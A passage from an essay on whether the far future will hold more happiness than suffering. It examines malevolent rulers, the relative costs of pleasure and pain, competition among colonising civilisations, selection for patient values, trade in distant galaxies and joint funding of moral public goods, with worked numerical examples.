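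Proportionate retribution would still use few resources. If each of the eight billion people alive today deserved a thousand years of punishment, the total would be eight trillion years. That is less than a billionth of a billionth of the years lived in the 10²⁹ lives that a millionth of the reachable stars could support on Bostrom's lower figure. New populations would include new wrongdoers, but if one person in a thousand spent a tenth of their life in punishment, punishment would take up a ten-thousandth of all years lived. Even if each year of punishment were as bad as 20 ordinary years are good, it would offset 0.2 per cent of the value of those lives.

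Some religious traditions have taught that the wicked deserve punishment without end. If a stable society in which people live for a century kept one person in a thousand alive afterwards to suffer for ever, the people being punished would be as numerous as everyone else after 100,000 years. Anger could also lead people to punish more than anyone would defend when calm. Persson and Savulescu observe that anger can build into rage, while gratitude has no equivalent extreme, and they see a considerable risk of excessive revenge.

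### Malevolent people in power

The value of r depends on how much cruel people control, which may be more than their share of the population. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made this argument in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people with strong tendencies towards psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Ruthlessness and skill at deception help such people gain power, particularly in violent or lawless times, and Althaus and Baumann think that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had these traits. They recommend work on tests for malevolence that a clever person could not cheat, which could help keep malevolent people out of the most powerful positions.

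Suppose one person in a thousand would spend a surplus on causing suffering, and 40 per cent of controllers would spend theirs on kindness. If cruel people are ten times as likely as others to become controllers, they make up about 1 per cent of controllers, and r is about 40. If they are a hundred times as likely, they make up about 9 per cent, and r falls to between 4 and 5. When a single controller decides everything, these percentages become probabilities. The expected ratio is the same, but there is a 1 or 9 per cent chance that nearly everything goes to causing suffering.

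Tyrants' cruelty is weak evidence that they would behave like this. Much of it served to frighten rivals and subjects, and a completely secure ruler would have less use for terror. MacAskill's suggestion that sadistic acts are partly about power also supports the hope that secure rulers would be less cruel. But a tyrant who lacks concern for others would do nothing to reduce suffering that is a by-product of other activities, and so could be responsible for enormous suffering without spending any resources to cause it. Malevolent rulers therefore matter even if r is high.

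### Whether suffering is cheaper to produce than happiness

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman used "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that produces as much pain as possible. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient (q = 1), because pleasure and pain make similar demands on awareness, memory and decision-making. If so, he wrote, "even quite weak benevolence" could be enough to make the future good.

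Human experience suggests that our worst possible experiences are much worse than our best are good. Persson and Savulescu point out that nobody would volunteer for the worst tortures to have the greatest pleasures, and that chronic depression has no joyful equivalent. MacAskill agrees about the asymmetry and counts it as a reason for pessimism, although he thinks the greater likelihood of very good futures outweighs it.

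Brauner and Grosse-Holz, crediting Shulman, give evolutionary explanations for why pain can be more intense than pleasure. An animal tries to cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so it has less time to learn from pain, which therefore needs to be stronger. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating can do it nearly as much good. An animal that never tired of eating would continue long after it had had enough, so pleasures evolved to fade. Pain needs less of a safeguard against being switched off, because an animal has to be hurt before it can learn to relieve pain, and finding a plant that does this is harder than continuing to eat.

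All these explanations concern animals that must survive and reproduce, but the designer of hedonium can set pleasure to its maximum and leave it there. Shulman therefore sees no reason to expect the difference to carry over to artificial minds, and thinks our intuitions mislead us because none of us has felt pleasure that intense.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied in the comments that the imbalance might have a more basic cause than evolution. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so perhaps far more mental states are painful than pleasant. Gwern added that stimulating a nerve easily causes pain but not pleasure. Shulman answered that evolved animals feel pain when their bodies go wrong because that is useful to them, and a designer need not copy this. He said pain has simpler wiring because nerves near the skin can detect damage directly, whereas no single nerve can detect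 that an animal's life is going well. This seems a good reply, since the number of ways a body can break down is little evidence of how much energy it takes to run a mind built to be happy.

Knutsson (2017) raises the harder problem that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Even if we named a unit of each, the question would have no clear meaning unless we knew what counted as one. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. But a machine that produced a great many of these might not strike us as suffering especially badly.

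The choice of unit can change the answer, even under the same assumptions about the world. Suppose that q is equally likely to be 20 or one twentieth, and that r is 5. Measured in units of happiness, cruel spending does about 10 units of harm on average for every 5 units of good done by kind spending, so the expected total is negative. Measured in units of suffering, kind spending does about 50 units of good on average for every unit of harm done by cruel spending, so the expected total is positive. Someone unsure about q therefore cannot just average their guesses, and would first have to find a scale on which happiness and suffering both keep a fixed size.

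Ole Martin Moen defends such a scale in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. That would make them comparable, but it would not make q equal to 1. Temperatures also lie on a single scale, yet they can fall only 273 degrees below zero Celsius and can rise many millions above it. Pleasure may also have a limit close to zero. Magnus Vinding, in an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes views on which people are moved mainly by bothersome needs and desires. If that is right, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, and so no pleasure to weigh against the worst pain. Most people would find this hard to reconcile with their best moments, which seem better than merely lacking nothing.

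Knutsson also notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the work of designing the hardware, which may be easier for pain than for pleasure. This matters less in larger projects, because a controller can copy a finished design across thousands of galaxies, making the design work per mind negligible. A difficult design could still deter a controller that barely cared, or go unfinished if the controller lost interest.

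### Complex value and simple suffering

Shulman's symmetry applies to pleasure and pain, but many people think a good life needs more than pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its users any experiences they wanted, and many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want real friends and achievements. If value is complex in this way, a kind controller has to supply friendship, freedom, knowledge and variety together, and leaving one out may spoil the rest. Suffering seems to need no such combination to be bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of only intense, mindless pleasure with a world of only intense physical pain. The first may be good, but hardly very good, while the second is vastly worse than nothing.

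If this is right, q could be well above 1 even if pleasure and pain take exactly the same energy. Suppose that a unit of resources can run one flourishing life among friends or 20 isolated minds in pain, each as bad as the flourishing life is good. Then q is 20, and deliberate spending does more good than harm if r is 40 but not if r is 10. Kind controllers might also aim at the wrong thing. If half of them left out some essential ingredient and created nothing of value, an r of 40 would be equivalent to an r of 20, and the good would only equal the harm. A cruel controller is less likely to make this mistake, because it needs only one ingredient.

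A reader of Shulman's post made a related point about minds with preferences about the outside world. If such a mind has accurate information, a controller can satisfy those preferences only by changing the world, which could take far more energy than running the mind. The controller may need no energy to frustrate them. But a controller could create minds with preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish to explore a planet that already exists.

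The complexity of value weakens the strong version of the cheap altruism argument more than the modest one. Forethought asks whether near-best futures are a big target, which a society could hit without aiming carefully, or a narrow one. If value has many necessary ingredients, the target is narrow, and controllers with good intentions could easily miss it. The modest version could still hold, because a life can be well worth living without variety or deep knowledge, as many actual lives are.

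The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much simple pleasure is worth. If a simple pleasure can make up for an equally intense pain, a controller that finds flourishing civilisations too difficult or resource-intensive to create can create simple pleasure instead, and q goes back to about 1. If simple pleasure is only a twentieth as good as the same amount of pain is bad, creating it is no better an option than creating flourishing civilisations. If simple pleasure is worth nothing, kind controllers must get every ingredient of flourishing right to do any good at all. That last view is hard to believe, because a person enjoying a warm bath is surely a little better off for it, with or without friendship and knowledge.

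## Competition among values for resources

Controllers, whether kind or cruel, can act on their wishes only with the resources they still hold at the time, and whatever they give to others before then does not help them grow. Suppose two groups spread from star to star, each generation launching the next. One puts everything into expansion. The other gives 1 per cent to the welfare of others, which makes each generation 1 per cent smaller than it would have been. After 100 generations the generous group is 37 per cent of the size of its rival, and after 1,000 it is less than one part in 20,000. If the expansion continued long enough, groups that gave nothing to others would hold almost all the resources.

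### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this worry mathematically. In the model, colonists send a "seed" to an "oasis", such as a star, grow there, and then launch seeds of their own. The colonies want different things, and nobody controls them. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

If colonists at the front could keep up with the frontier and still multiply, any who gave up that growth for more speed would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until nobody at the front has any growth left to trade for speed. At that point, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. If only one seed in a trillion survives the journey, a colony has to launch a trillion, which leaves nothing for happy lives or anything else that does not help it launch seeds.

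Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The trunks represent resources that cannot support rapid growth, which might include most of a star's light and mass. A slower civilisation could still use them. Hanson acknowledges that he has hardly considered later colonists with different preferences.

His result holds only if colonies with varied values compete over many generations with no authority above them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

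### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In a 2012 essay whose comments contain the early version of the cheap altruism argument, Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians' kindness would hardly matter. But an even split could be half as good as a universe settled by the Eudaimonians alone.

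Shulman expects a nearly even split, because the Eudaimonians can behave just like the Locusts until they have reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, their probes differ only in carrying an extra instruction about what to do afterwards, or an instruction to obey later orders. A probe that can rebuild an industrial civilisation carries an enormous amount of information, and Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might add a billionth to it. Data storage is only a small part of the probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days at nearly the speed of light.

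If the two civilisations start ten light years apart, each has a head start of up to ten years towards the galaxies on its own side. A lag of four days then reduces the Eudaimonians' share of the most distant galaxies from 50 per cent to 49.95 per cent. Shulman thinks luck, such as collisions on the way, would matter far more.

Hesitating could lose the Eudaimonians much more than the extra instruction would. By the same geometry, they would get 45 per cent of the most distant galaxies if they spent a year debating whether to launch, and almost none if they spent ten years. A ten-year delay would matter little, though, if chance made arrival times vary by thousands of years. But a civilisation that wanted to reflect for a million years before acting would probably have to launch first and reflect while its probes were on their way.

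The expansion of space also confines the race to the affectable universe, so it ends long before a speed penalty of one trillionth can add up to a large disadvantage. Without that limit, even this penalty would eventually decide the race, since after a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind and the Locusts would have surrounded them. The Eudaimonians also have less reason to use resources for extra speed as unclaimed galaxies run out.

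Selection has few generations in which to act if the race is short, particularly if each probe travels a long way. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short jumps, while probes that fly directly between galaxies go through few. If the race lasted only ten generations, the group that gave away 1 per cent each generation would still be 90 per cent as large as its rival.

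Sandberg also finds that sending probes at high speed need not use up much of the universe's resources. With perfect conversion of mass into energy, one solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes towards each of 10²² stars at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. Faster probes would need more fuel, but collisions with dust and gas limit their speed, and the fuel needed to reach that limit is a tiny fraction of the resources the probes could reach.

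His results are less reassuring about who wins, because they favor the richer group. If two groups start from the same place and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one can copy every launch at a slightly higher speed and arrive first everywhere. The poorer group has a chance only if both reach the speed limit. Each may then launch extra probes in the hope that one of its own gets through first, which could use up any amount of resources. An even split therefore requires the Eudaimonians to start with about as much as the Locusts. Shulman thinks they may well start with more, because the first launch requires a huge effort and hardly anyone would support creating Locusts.

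The last threat is that the Eudaimonians' descendants might turn into Locusts. Living things mutate because reproduction makes errors, but computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct the differences. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point in the code, a probe that keeps three copies and follows the majority has only about a three-in-a-trillion chance of a wrong instruction there. This protects against accidental errors, but it does not stop an intelligent probe from reinterpreting its instructions or deciding that it no longer agrees with them.

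### Self-control and defence

Hanson replied in the comments that the strategy could work for a group that controlled much of the initial frontier. The group would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and start using an oasis only once it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is different from finding a human with that much patience.

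Hanson's 2008 chapter partly supports Shulman. Competition at the frontier selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, because a lineage can keep its place while sparing a tiny fraction of its resources at distant oases. Those settlers could repopulate the surrounding region and hold it against newcomers. The eventual fate of most of the colonised universe would then depend on what those settlers wanted, which Hanson thinks could be somewhat arbitrary. This is better for altruists than a universe whose resources have been used up by colonisation, but they would get only as much territory as settlers with their values happened to hold.

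Another reader objected that settled oases might be hard to defend, in which case everyone would have to put all their resources into weapons to survive. Hanson expects oases to be easy to defend because only an invader has to cross interstellar space. He therefore expects that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use more resources than it gained. Sandberg likewise assumes that nobody can gain by seizing settled resources, partly because the owners could destroy them first. These arguments apply only to attackers who want resources, so a fanatic who wants to destroy the Eudaimonians' worlds could still be a threat. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons might reduce the resources needed for destruction enough to make it practical.

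Shulman conceded that the need for defence might prevent very slow projects, such as waiting for the universe to cool so that each unit of energy supports more computation. A civilisation under threat could at least use its resources quickly. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using them too early at a factor of 10³⁰, so early use could weaken the strong version of the cheap altruism argument far more than the diversion of resources to weapons. The modest version can still hold when most resources go to defence. If the Eudaimonians held half the galaxies and devoted 90 per cent of their resources to defence, they could still use 5 per cent of all resources for happy lives, which is 50,000 times the millionth that the modest version requires.

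### Selection for patience

If Shulman is right, altruists can keep up with their rivals. Christiano went further in *Why might the future be good?* and argued that selection would favour people who care about the distant future, and eventually remove preferences about what happens to oneself. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about future generations may have more children, and those who care about how government works in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes.

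Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 4 per cent of the fortune each year and the other 1 per cent. After a century, the saver owns about 95 per cent of their combined wealth, and after two centuries 99.7 per cent.

Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not yet produced a world full of patient altruists. Animals, including people, rarely plan far ahead, so those with a direct urge to reproduce multiplied. People also cannot reliably copy their values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff, who gradually bring its values closer to everybody else's. If people could build successors that planned well and kept their makers' values, selection would no longer favour those who want to expand for its own sake over those who expand to do something else later.

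Christiano put the chance that we would get through this change with our values intact at between 50 and 90 per cent. He also guessed that a world shaped by humanity's long-term wishes, combined through successful bargaining, would be worse than one shaped by his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not 1,000.

But patience can serve any long-term aim. Someone who wants the whole galaxy to worship one god has the same reason to save as someone who wants it to be happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this objection in their essay for Forethought, and add that patient people can be selfish. Christiano expected selfishness to die out because he assumed a narrow idea of the self. A person who could live for a billion years, or who counted future copies as themselves, would have a strong selfish reason to save.

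Selection for patience may also be too slow to have much effect. If the savers in the example began with 1 per cent of all wealth, they would need more than 150 years to reach half. After 20 years they would have less than 2 per cent. If people divide up the cosmos within a few decades of developing advanced AI, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think possible, the savers will have gained very little by then.

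The cheap altruism argument relies on ordinary people who hardly care about others, and they have no special reason to save. People who care a great deal about others save the most for their sake. Selection for patience could therefore shift influence from ordinary people to devoted altruists and fanatics.

### Altruists and fanatics in a model of growth

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread through a population:

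dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, and fᵢ is the rate at which the group grows, whether through births or converts. The population's average growth rate, f̄, weights each group by its share. A group's share rises when the group grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly.

Suppose first that there are only altruists, who care about the long-term future and roughly share Christiano's values, and short-termists, who do not. The altruists start with 1 per cent of the population and grow at a rate of 1.1 per step, compared with 1 for the short-termists, so their share rises towards 100 per cent. Crawford says that it reaches 5 per cent within 7 steps, but the equation gives about 17 steps to reach 5 per cent and about 46 to reach half. A step could be a year or a decade, depending on how fast values spread.

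Crawford then adds fanatics, such as religious extremists and ethnic supremacists, who also care strongly about the long-term future but want a very different one. They start with 0.2 per cent of the population and grow at a rate of 1.8. The altruists start with 1 per cent and grow at 1.5, and everyone else grows at 1. Solving the equation gives the following shares.

| Step | Altruists | Fanatics | Short-termists |
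|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Under 0.01% |

The altruists' share grows while most people are short-termists, because the average growth rate is then close to 1. The fanatics raise the average as they multiply, and the altruists' share peaks at just above 20 per cent when the average reaches 1.5. By then the fanatics already make up half the population. By step 52 fewer than one person in a million is an altruist, so even the modest version of the cheap altruism argument would be in doubt if nobody had divided up the resources before then.

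This outcome requires the fanatics to keep their advantage forever, which Crawford calls rather implausible. In another of his examples, several fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, and each group's rate falls to 0.8 between turns. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists can eventually outnumber them all because their steady rate of 1.5 is higher than any fanatical group's average.

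It is hard to say which groups will grow fastest in reality. Crawford grants that altruism appeals to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, and that altruists may make better use of technology. But he thinks fanatics recruit well in a crisis, when people want simple answers and a strong group to belong to. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power, while altruists hold back because they worry about large risks and about whether their own values are right. A world of vast abundance might have fewer crises, which would help the altruists, but fanatics could win before that abundance arrived.

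Crawford's model starts with two simplifications: everyone has equal influence, and no early decision permanently fixes society's values. He then suggests weighting people by their influence, but this combines wealth, military power and persuasiveness into a single growth rate that nobody knows how to estimate. The model also puts each person in exactly one group, so the mostly selfish but slightly altruistic person on whom the cheap altruism argument depends would count as a short-termist and disappear from the model.

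The worked examples also assume that nobody reacts to the fanatics' success. In nature, a species that becomes very common often attracts predators and competitors specialised in beating it. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, compares this with people banding together against someone who is taking over. Crawford's equation can include such a reaction. Suppose the fanatics' growth rate falls from 1.8 by 0.01 for each percentage point of the population they hold. Once they hold 30 per cent, both groups grow at 1.5, so the fanatics stop gaining and the altruists end up with the other 70 per cent.

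Millidge also argues that competition can produce good values as well as destroy them. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so people evolved affection, a sense of fairness and anger at cheats. Competing AIs might develop something similar, but only if they have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, deal with one another repeatedly and can remember who cheated. Colonists racing apart at nearly the speed of light would have few such dealings, so the argument applies better to crowded regions behind the frontier. Such competition also favours kindness mainly towards those who can return it. A digital mind built as a tool and unable to bargain or retaliate would gain little from its owners' ability to cooperate with one another.

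### Who ends up with the distant galaxies

Owners can also gain resources by buying them, which could happen much faster than selection. Many people have wants that a small part of one galaxy would satisfy, and they would gladly trade distant galaxies for something closer to home. Anyone with a linear preference would also be glad to accept the distant galaxies in exchange.

Suppose 100 people each own 1 per cent of the Milky Way and 1 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Ninety of them just want to live well near home. The other ten have linear preferences, and one of those ten is an altruist. If the ten trade their shares of the Milky Way for all the distant galaxies the ninety own, each of the ninety gives up 200 million galaxies for about 220 million nearby stars. All 100 people are better off by their own standards, and the altruist now owns 10 per cent of the distant galaxies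 instead of 1 per cent.

Impatience would make such deals even more lopsided. A person who values the future 3 per cent less for each year of delay would trade a unit of resources in a thousand years' time for less than a trillionth of a unit today. Reaching another large galaxy would take at least two million years. Patient owners could therefore acquire nearly everything beyond the Milky Way without waiting centuries for their savings to grow.

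The example's numbers match Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If that guess is right and nearly all altruists have linear preferences, then about one person in ten has linear preferences of some kind, and trade could multiply the altruists' share by up to ten. The gain shrinks if more people have such preferences. With fifty linear owners instead of ten, the altruist would end up with only 2 per cent.

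Trade raises the share of the other linear owners just as much. If the ninety would have left their distant galaxies empty, the altruist and the nine others each end up with ten times as many galaxies to use. Any good the altruist does and any harm the nine others do both grow tenfold, so a future that would have been slightly bad becomes ten times as bad.

The timing of the sale matters most for people who are only slightly altruistic. When the agent from the basic calculation, with an altruistic weight of one in a million, is 10,000 times richer than a comfortable person today, it has not yet reached the million units at which it would begin to give. It still values one more unit for itself as much as 100 units for others, so it would sell its claim to a distant galaxy for little more than a hundredth of the resources there. A collector or a fanatic would pay that. If the agent later became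 a billion times richer than a comfortable person today, it would want to spend nearly everything on others, but somebody else would already own the galaxies. It would avoid selling too early only if it foresaw how rich it was going to be, or if nobody could sell such claims until everyone was rich.

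## Joint funding, trade and threats among many owners

Owners who keep their galaxies can still agree on how to use them. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of happy strangers, and cares nothing for anybody else's copies. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create happy strangers instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of happy strangers, which they value a thousand times as much.

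Forethought opens its 2026 article on moral public goods with this example. A moral public good is something that many people value for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The copies are idiosyncratic goods, because only the person who buys them values them. Under the agreement, each owner who contributes a galaxy gets the others to contribute theirs, so each owner's contribution leads to a million times as much help as it would alone, without anyone becoming kinder.

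### From poor relief to galaxies

The idea began as an argument about poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to give only if everyone else did. Neighbours in a small community can put pressure on anyone who holds back, but this mostly doesn't work in a large, impersonal society. Friedman, who opposed most government programmes, accepted this as a reason for the state to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. He thought the only way to decide how generous that minimum should be was by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

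Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned this into a formal model. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Moving some of Mutt's money to Jeff can then leave both better off by their own standards, so an economist can recommend it without weighing one man's loss against the other's gain. With only the two of them, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many Mutts, each may leave the giving to the others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested that this temptation is the reason for having a government. According to Kuehn (2022), in *The Hardest of All the Problems*, their colleague James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution but had largely abandoned it by the mid-1970s.

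Joint funding can benefit everyone even if people have very little altruism. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, considers people who value a stranger's wellbeing at 0.00001 of their own. If 100,000 such people each pay a dollar in tax, strangers receive $100,000. At that weight, this is worth a dollar to each taxpayer even if the strangers are no poorer than the taxpayers. If the strangers are poorer, everybody gains.

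Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. If satisfaction is logarithmic in income, a coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. But the noble gives each peasant only a millionth of the weight he gives himself, so he values keeping a coin a hundred times as much as giving it away. A tax of one coin on every noble raises a thousand coins for the peasants, which he values ten times as much as keeping his own coin. The nobles would favour raising the tax until the peasants as a group had as much income as the nobles. That would take 45 per cent of the nobles' income and make each peasant five and a half times as rich.

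Christiano was answering David Friedman's argument that if nearly everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone kind will do it without the state. In Christiano's example, all the nobles want the peasants to have more, but no noble will pay for it alone. Forethought notes the irony that David Friedman had overlooked a point made by his own father.

It is less clear that people today see distant poverty this way. If they did, they would probably press hard for binding international agreements on foreign aid. The United Nations adopted an aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 1970, but the target is not binding and most donor countries have never reached it. This may be because voters care little, or only because it is hard to hold states to any promise.

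### Ten billion owners and 100 trillion dollars

In Forethought's main example, a person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025 y + (5 × 10⁻¹²) g

where x is what they spend on basic comforts, y is what they spend on private projects such as simulations of themselves, and g is what everybody together spends on a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. All three are in dollars. A dollar for someone's private project is worth five billion times as much to them as a dollar for the shared good. The world's total wealth is $100 trillion.

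A single ruler who owned the whole fortune would spend $400 on comforts, the rest on simulations and nothing on the civilisations, for the reasons given in the discussion of slow-saturating wants. Spending it all on the civilisations instead would cut the ruler's satisfaction from 2.5 trillion units to about 500.

If the money is instead divided equally among ten billion people, each has $10,000. Another dollar spent on comforts adds 1/(2√x) units, where x is the amount already spent on them, and this falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. If people cannot coordinate, each therefore spends $400 on comforts and the other $9,600 on a private project. A dollar spent on the shared good would add only five trillionths of a unit, so again nobody contributes to it.

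If all ten billion agree to act together, every dollar that one of them commits comes with a dollar from each of the others. The shared good gets $10 billion, and each person gains

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

That is twice what a dollar adds when spent on a private project, so they stop funding private projects. They also cut their spending on comforts to $100 each (x = 100), where another dollar of comfort also adds 0.05. Each person spends the remaining $9,900 on the shared good.

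| | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good | Satisfaction of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion owners, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing | 260 |
| Ten billion owners, coordinated | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion | 505 |

This is the best reply to the worry that a selfish want that never saturates will leave nothing for altruism. In this example, 99 per cent of the world's wealth goes to the shared good, even though an owner values it at one five-billionth of a private project, far below the one in a million that the cheap altruism argument usually assumes.

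A jointly committed dollar beats a private one only if more than five billion people take part. If only four billion cared about the civilisations, a joint dollar would add 0.02 units, less than a private dollar would, and they would all keep their private projects. The number of owners needed rises in proportion to how much more people value private goods than shared ones. Forethought finds it quite plausible that this ratio will be a few thousand or a few million, and somewhat plausible that it will be a few billion.

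Joint funding also depends on the owners wanting similar things. With ten billion owners, a dollar put into the joint fund is worth only twice a dollar spent privately. If they disagreed about what makes a civilisation flourish, and settled on a compromise that each valued less than half as much as their own ideal, they would do better to spend the money privately. A million owners who valued private goods only a thousand times as much as altruistic ones would still gain from a far worse compromise.

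### Free riders, taxes and contracts

Every owner in the coordinated group would gain by leaving it. Someone who went back to spending $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations would get 260 units from that, plus 495 from the civilisations everyone else was still funding, for a total of 755 instead of 505. Losing their $9,900 contribution would reduce each person's satisfaction by only about a twenty-millionth of a unit. All ten billion owners have this incentive, so without enforcement they would all leave and end up with 260 units each.

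Suppliers of some public goods can exclude people who don't pay. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, for example, because ships that used the harbour got most of the benefit. Nobody can be excluded from a moral public good in this way, because everyone who wanted the civilisations to exist gets what they wanted once the civilisations exist, whether or not they paid.

Governments get round the free-rider problem by taxing people. All ten billion owners in the example would vote for a 99 per cent tax to fund the shared good, because it would raise each owner's satisfaction from 260 to 505. But the satisfaction of someone who put no value on the civilisations would fall from 260 to 10. Friedman saw the danger that a majority would tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and the only remedy he could suggest was the electorate's self-restraint. A government that follows the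 majority will also neglect shared goods that only a minority wants. Forethought accepts these drawbacks and favours spreading power widely among people who live under one government, or a few, able to tax them. Millions of independent states with no authority above them would have the same free-rider problem as individuals. Social pressure seems unlikely to solve it, because such pressure probably works best in communities of a few hundred or a few thousand.

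In an assurance contract, people voluntarily promise to contribute only if enough others do. If everybody has to sign, one confused or stubborn person can stop the project. If 90 per cent have to sign, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought modelled this with 1,000 people who valued the shared good at 1 per cent of private spending. Each decided whether to sign without knowing what the others would do, and the signatories paid $1 each if at least 900 signed. When everybody signs with the same probability and nobody can gain by changing theirs, that probability is about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time.

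The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent of private spending, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. At 0.001 per cent it nearly always fails, although success would give each signatory $900 worth of benefit for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success in that case at 0.001 per cent, but its equation gives about 0.1 per cent. Offering signatories a small reward if the contract fails makes little difference, because people can still hope that it will succeed without them. Schemes that match contributions need an outside source of money. Forethought has looked less closely at arrangements with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid before, and allows that one of these might work.

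Advanced technology could make free-riding easier. An owner who saw a joint funding contract coming could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The organisers would know that this owner would refuse to sign and leave them out, and the other owners would pay for the good that this owner used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign, and the owners would have destroyed the slight kindness that the cheap altruism argument depends on. The organisers could announce in advance that they would include anyone who had ever cared, but an owner might alter their own mind before the announcement.

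### Where joint funding fails

An agreement would change nothing for people who give a fixed share of their resources, as donors in field experiments roughly do. It also would not matter whether one such person or ten billion held the wealth.

Dividing up wealth can do harm if the owners cannot coordinate. Suppose a world has ten million units of wealth, and each person's satisfaction is √x + g/1000, where x is what they spend on their own comforts and g is the total everyone gives to a shared good. A single ruler would keep 250,000 units and give away the rest, which is 97.5 per cent of the total. A hundred uncoordinated owners with 100,000 units each would give nothing, because each would start giving only after keeping 250,000. If they could coordinate, each would keep 25 units, and together they would give away 99.975 per cent.

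In some cases a single ruler gives more than even a coordinated group. Suppose each person wants one unit of comfort more than a unit of the shared good, even a jointly funded one, and has no use for a second unit of comfort. If there are 1,000 units in all, a ruler keeps one and gives away 999, while a thousand owners with one unit each keep everything. This matters when wealth is scarce, but if ten billion people shared 20 billion galaxies, each could satisfy this want with a tiny part of one galaxy and have nearly two left over.

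But a ruler with a private want that never saturates would give nothing, and no one else could change that. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, add that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral view. Their concern and the worked example both favour spreading power widely, provided people can coordinate.

Even people who can coordinate may prefer to do so with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of himself, at 0.01 if it benefits his nation and at 0.0001 if it goes to a good that all ten billion people share. If a billion nationalists each commit one unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to him. If all ten billion people each commit one unit to the universal good, the total is worth only 1 million to him. He will therefore join the nationalists,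 and would choose the global agreement only if he valued the universal good at more than a tenth of the national one. On the total view, a nation that filled its galaxies with happy citizens would still do much good. The same preference for one's own group could lead humanity to fund only happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could be much happier with the same resources. It would also do nothing for sentient tools that no group counted as its own.

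### Cooperation between agents who never meet

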